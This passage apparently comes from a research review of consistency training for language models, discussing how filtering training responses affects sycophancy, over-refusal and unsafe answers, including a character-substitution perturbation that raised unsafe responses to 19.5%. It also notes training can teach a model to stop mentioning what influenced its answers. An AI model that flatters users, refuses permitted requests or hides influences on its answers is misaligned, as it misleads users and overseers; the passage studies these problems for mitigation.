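A developer with an answer key could remove the 20 wrong responses in the opening example before training, as Chen and colleagues do. The model would no longer be trained on its mistakes, but it wouldn't learn to correct them either. The remaining data would also contain only questions that the model can already answer.

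Filtering is less reliable without an answer key. Africa and Mani tested a method that kept a response only if it agreed with the model's answer in another format, and this raised sycophancy by an average of 4.2 points. They also tried choosing responses with a separate reward model, a common step in training chatbots. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average increase was just 1.5 points. A filter for agreement or general quality can therefore keep sycophantic responses. Gautam and Shah's repair worked with or without a filter for harmful responses, probably because the clean responses were almost never harmful.

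The balance of the remaining data matters too. Irpan and colleagues kept only pairs whose target was a refusal, which probably contributed to over-refusal. Training only on harmless examples can instead increase unsafe responses. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026), eight character substitutions raised a model's rate of unsafe responses from zero to 19.5%. Two forms of consistency training reduced the rate to 1% or less, but a version trained only on harmless examples reached 26.5%.

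Even if the developer filters out every incorrect clean response, the other two harms remain possible. A correct response to the clean prompt still omits the user's remark, so training on it can teach the model to stop mentioning what influenced its answers. A booking for Friday is correct for the clean prompt but wrong if the perturbed prompt asks for Saturday. The developer must also check the target response against the perturbed prompt to catch this error.
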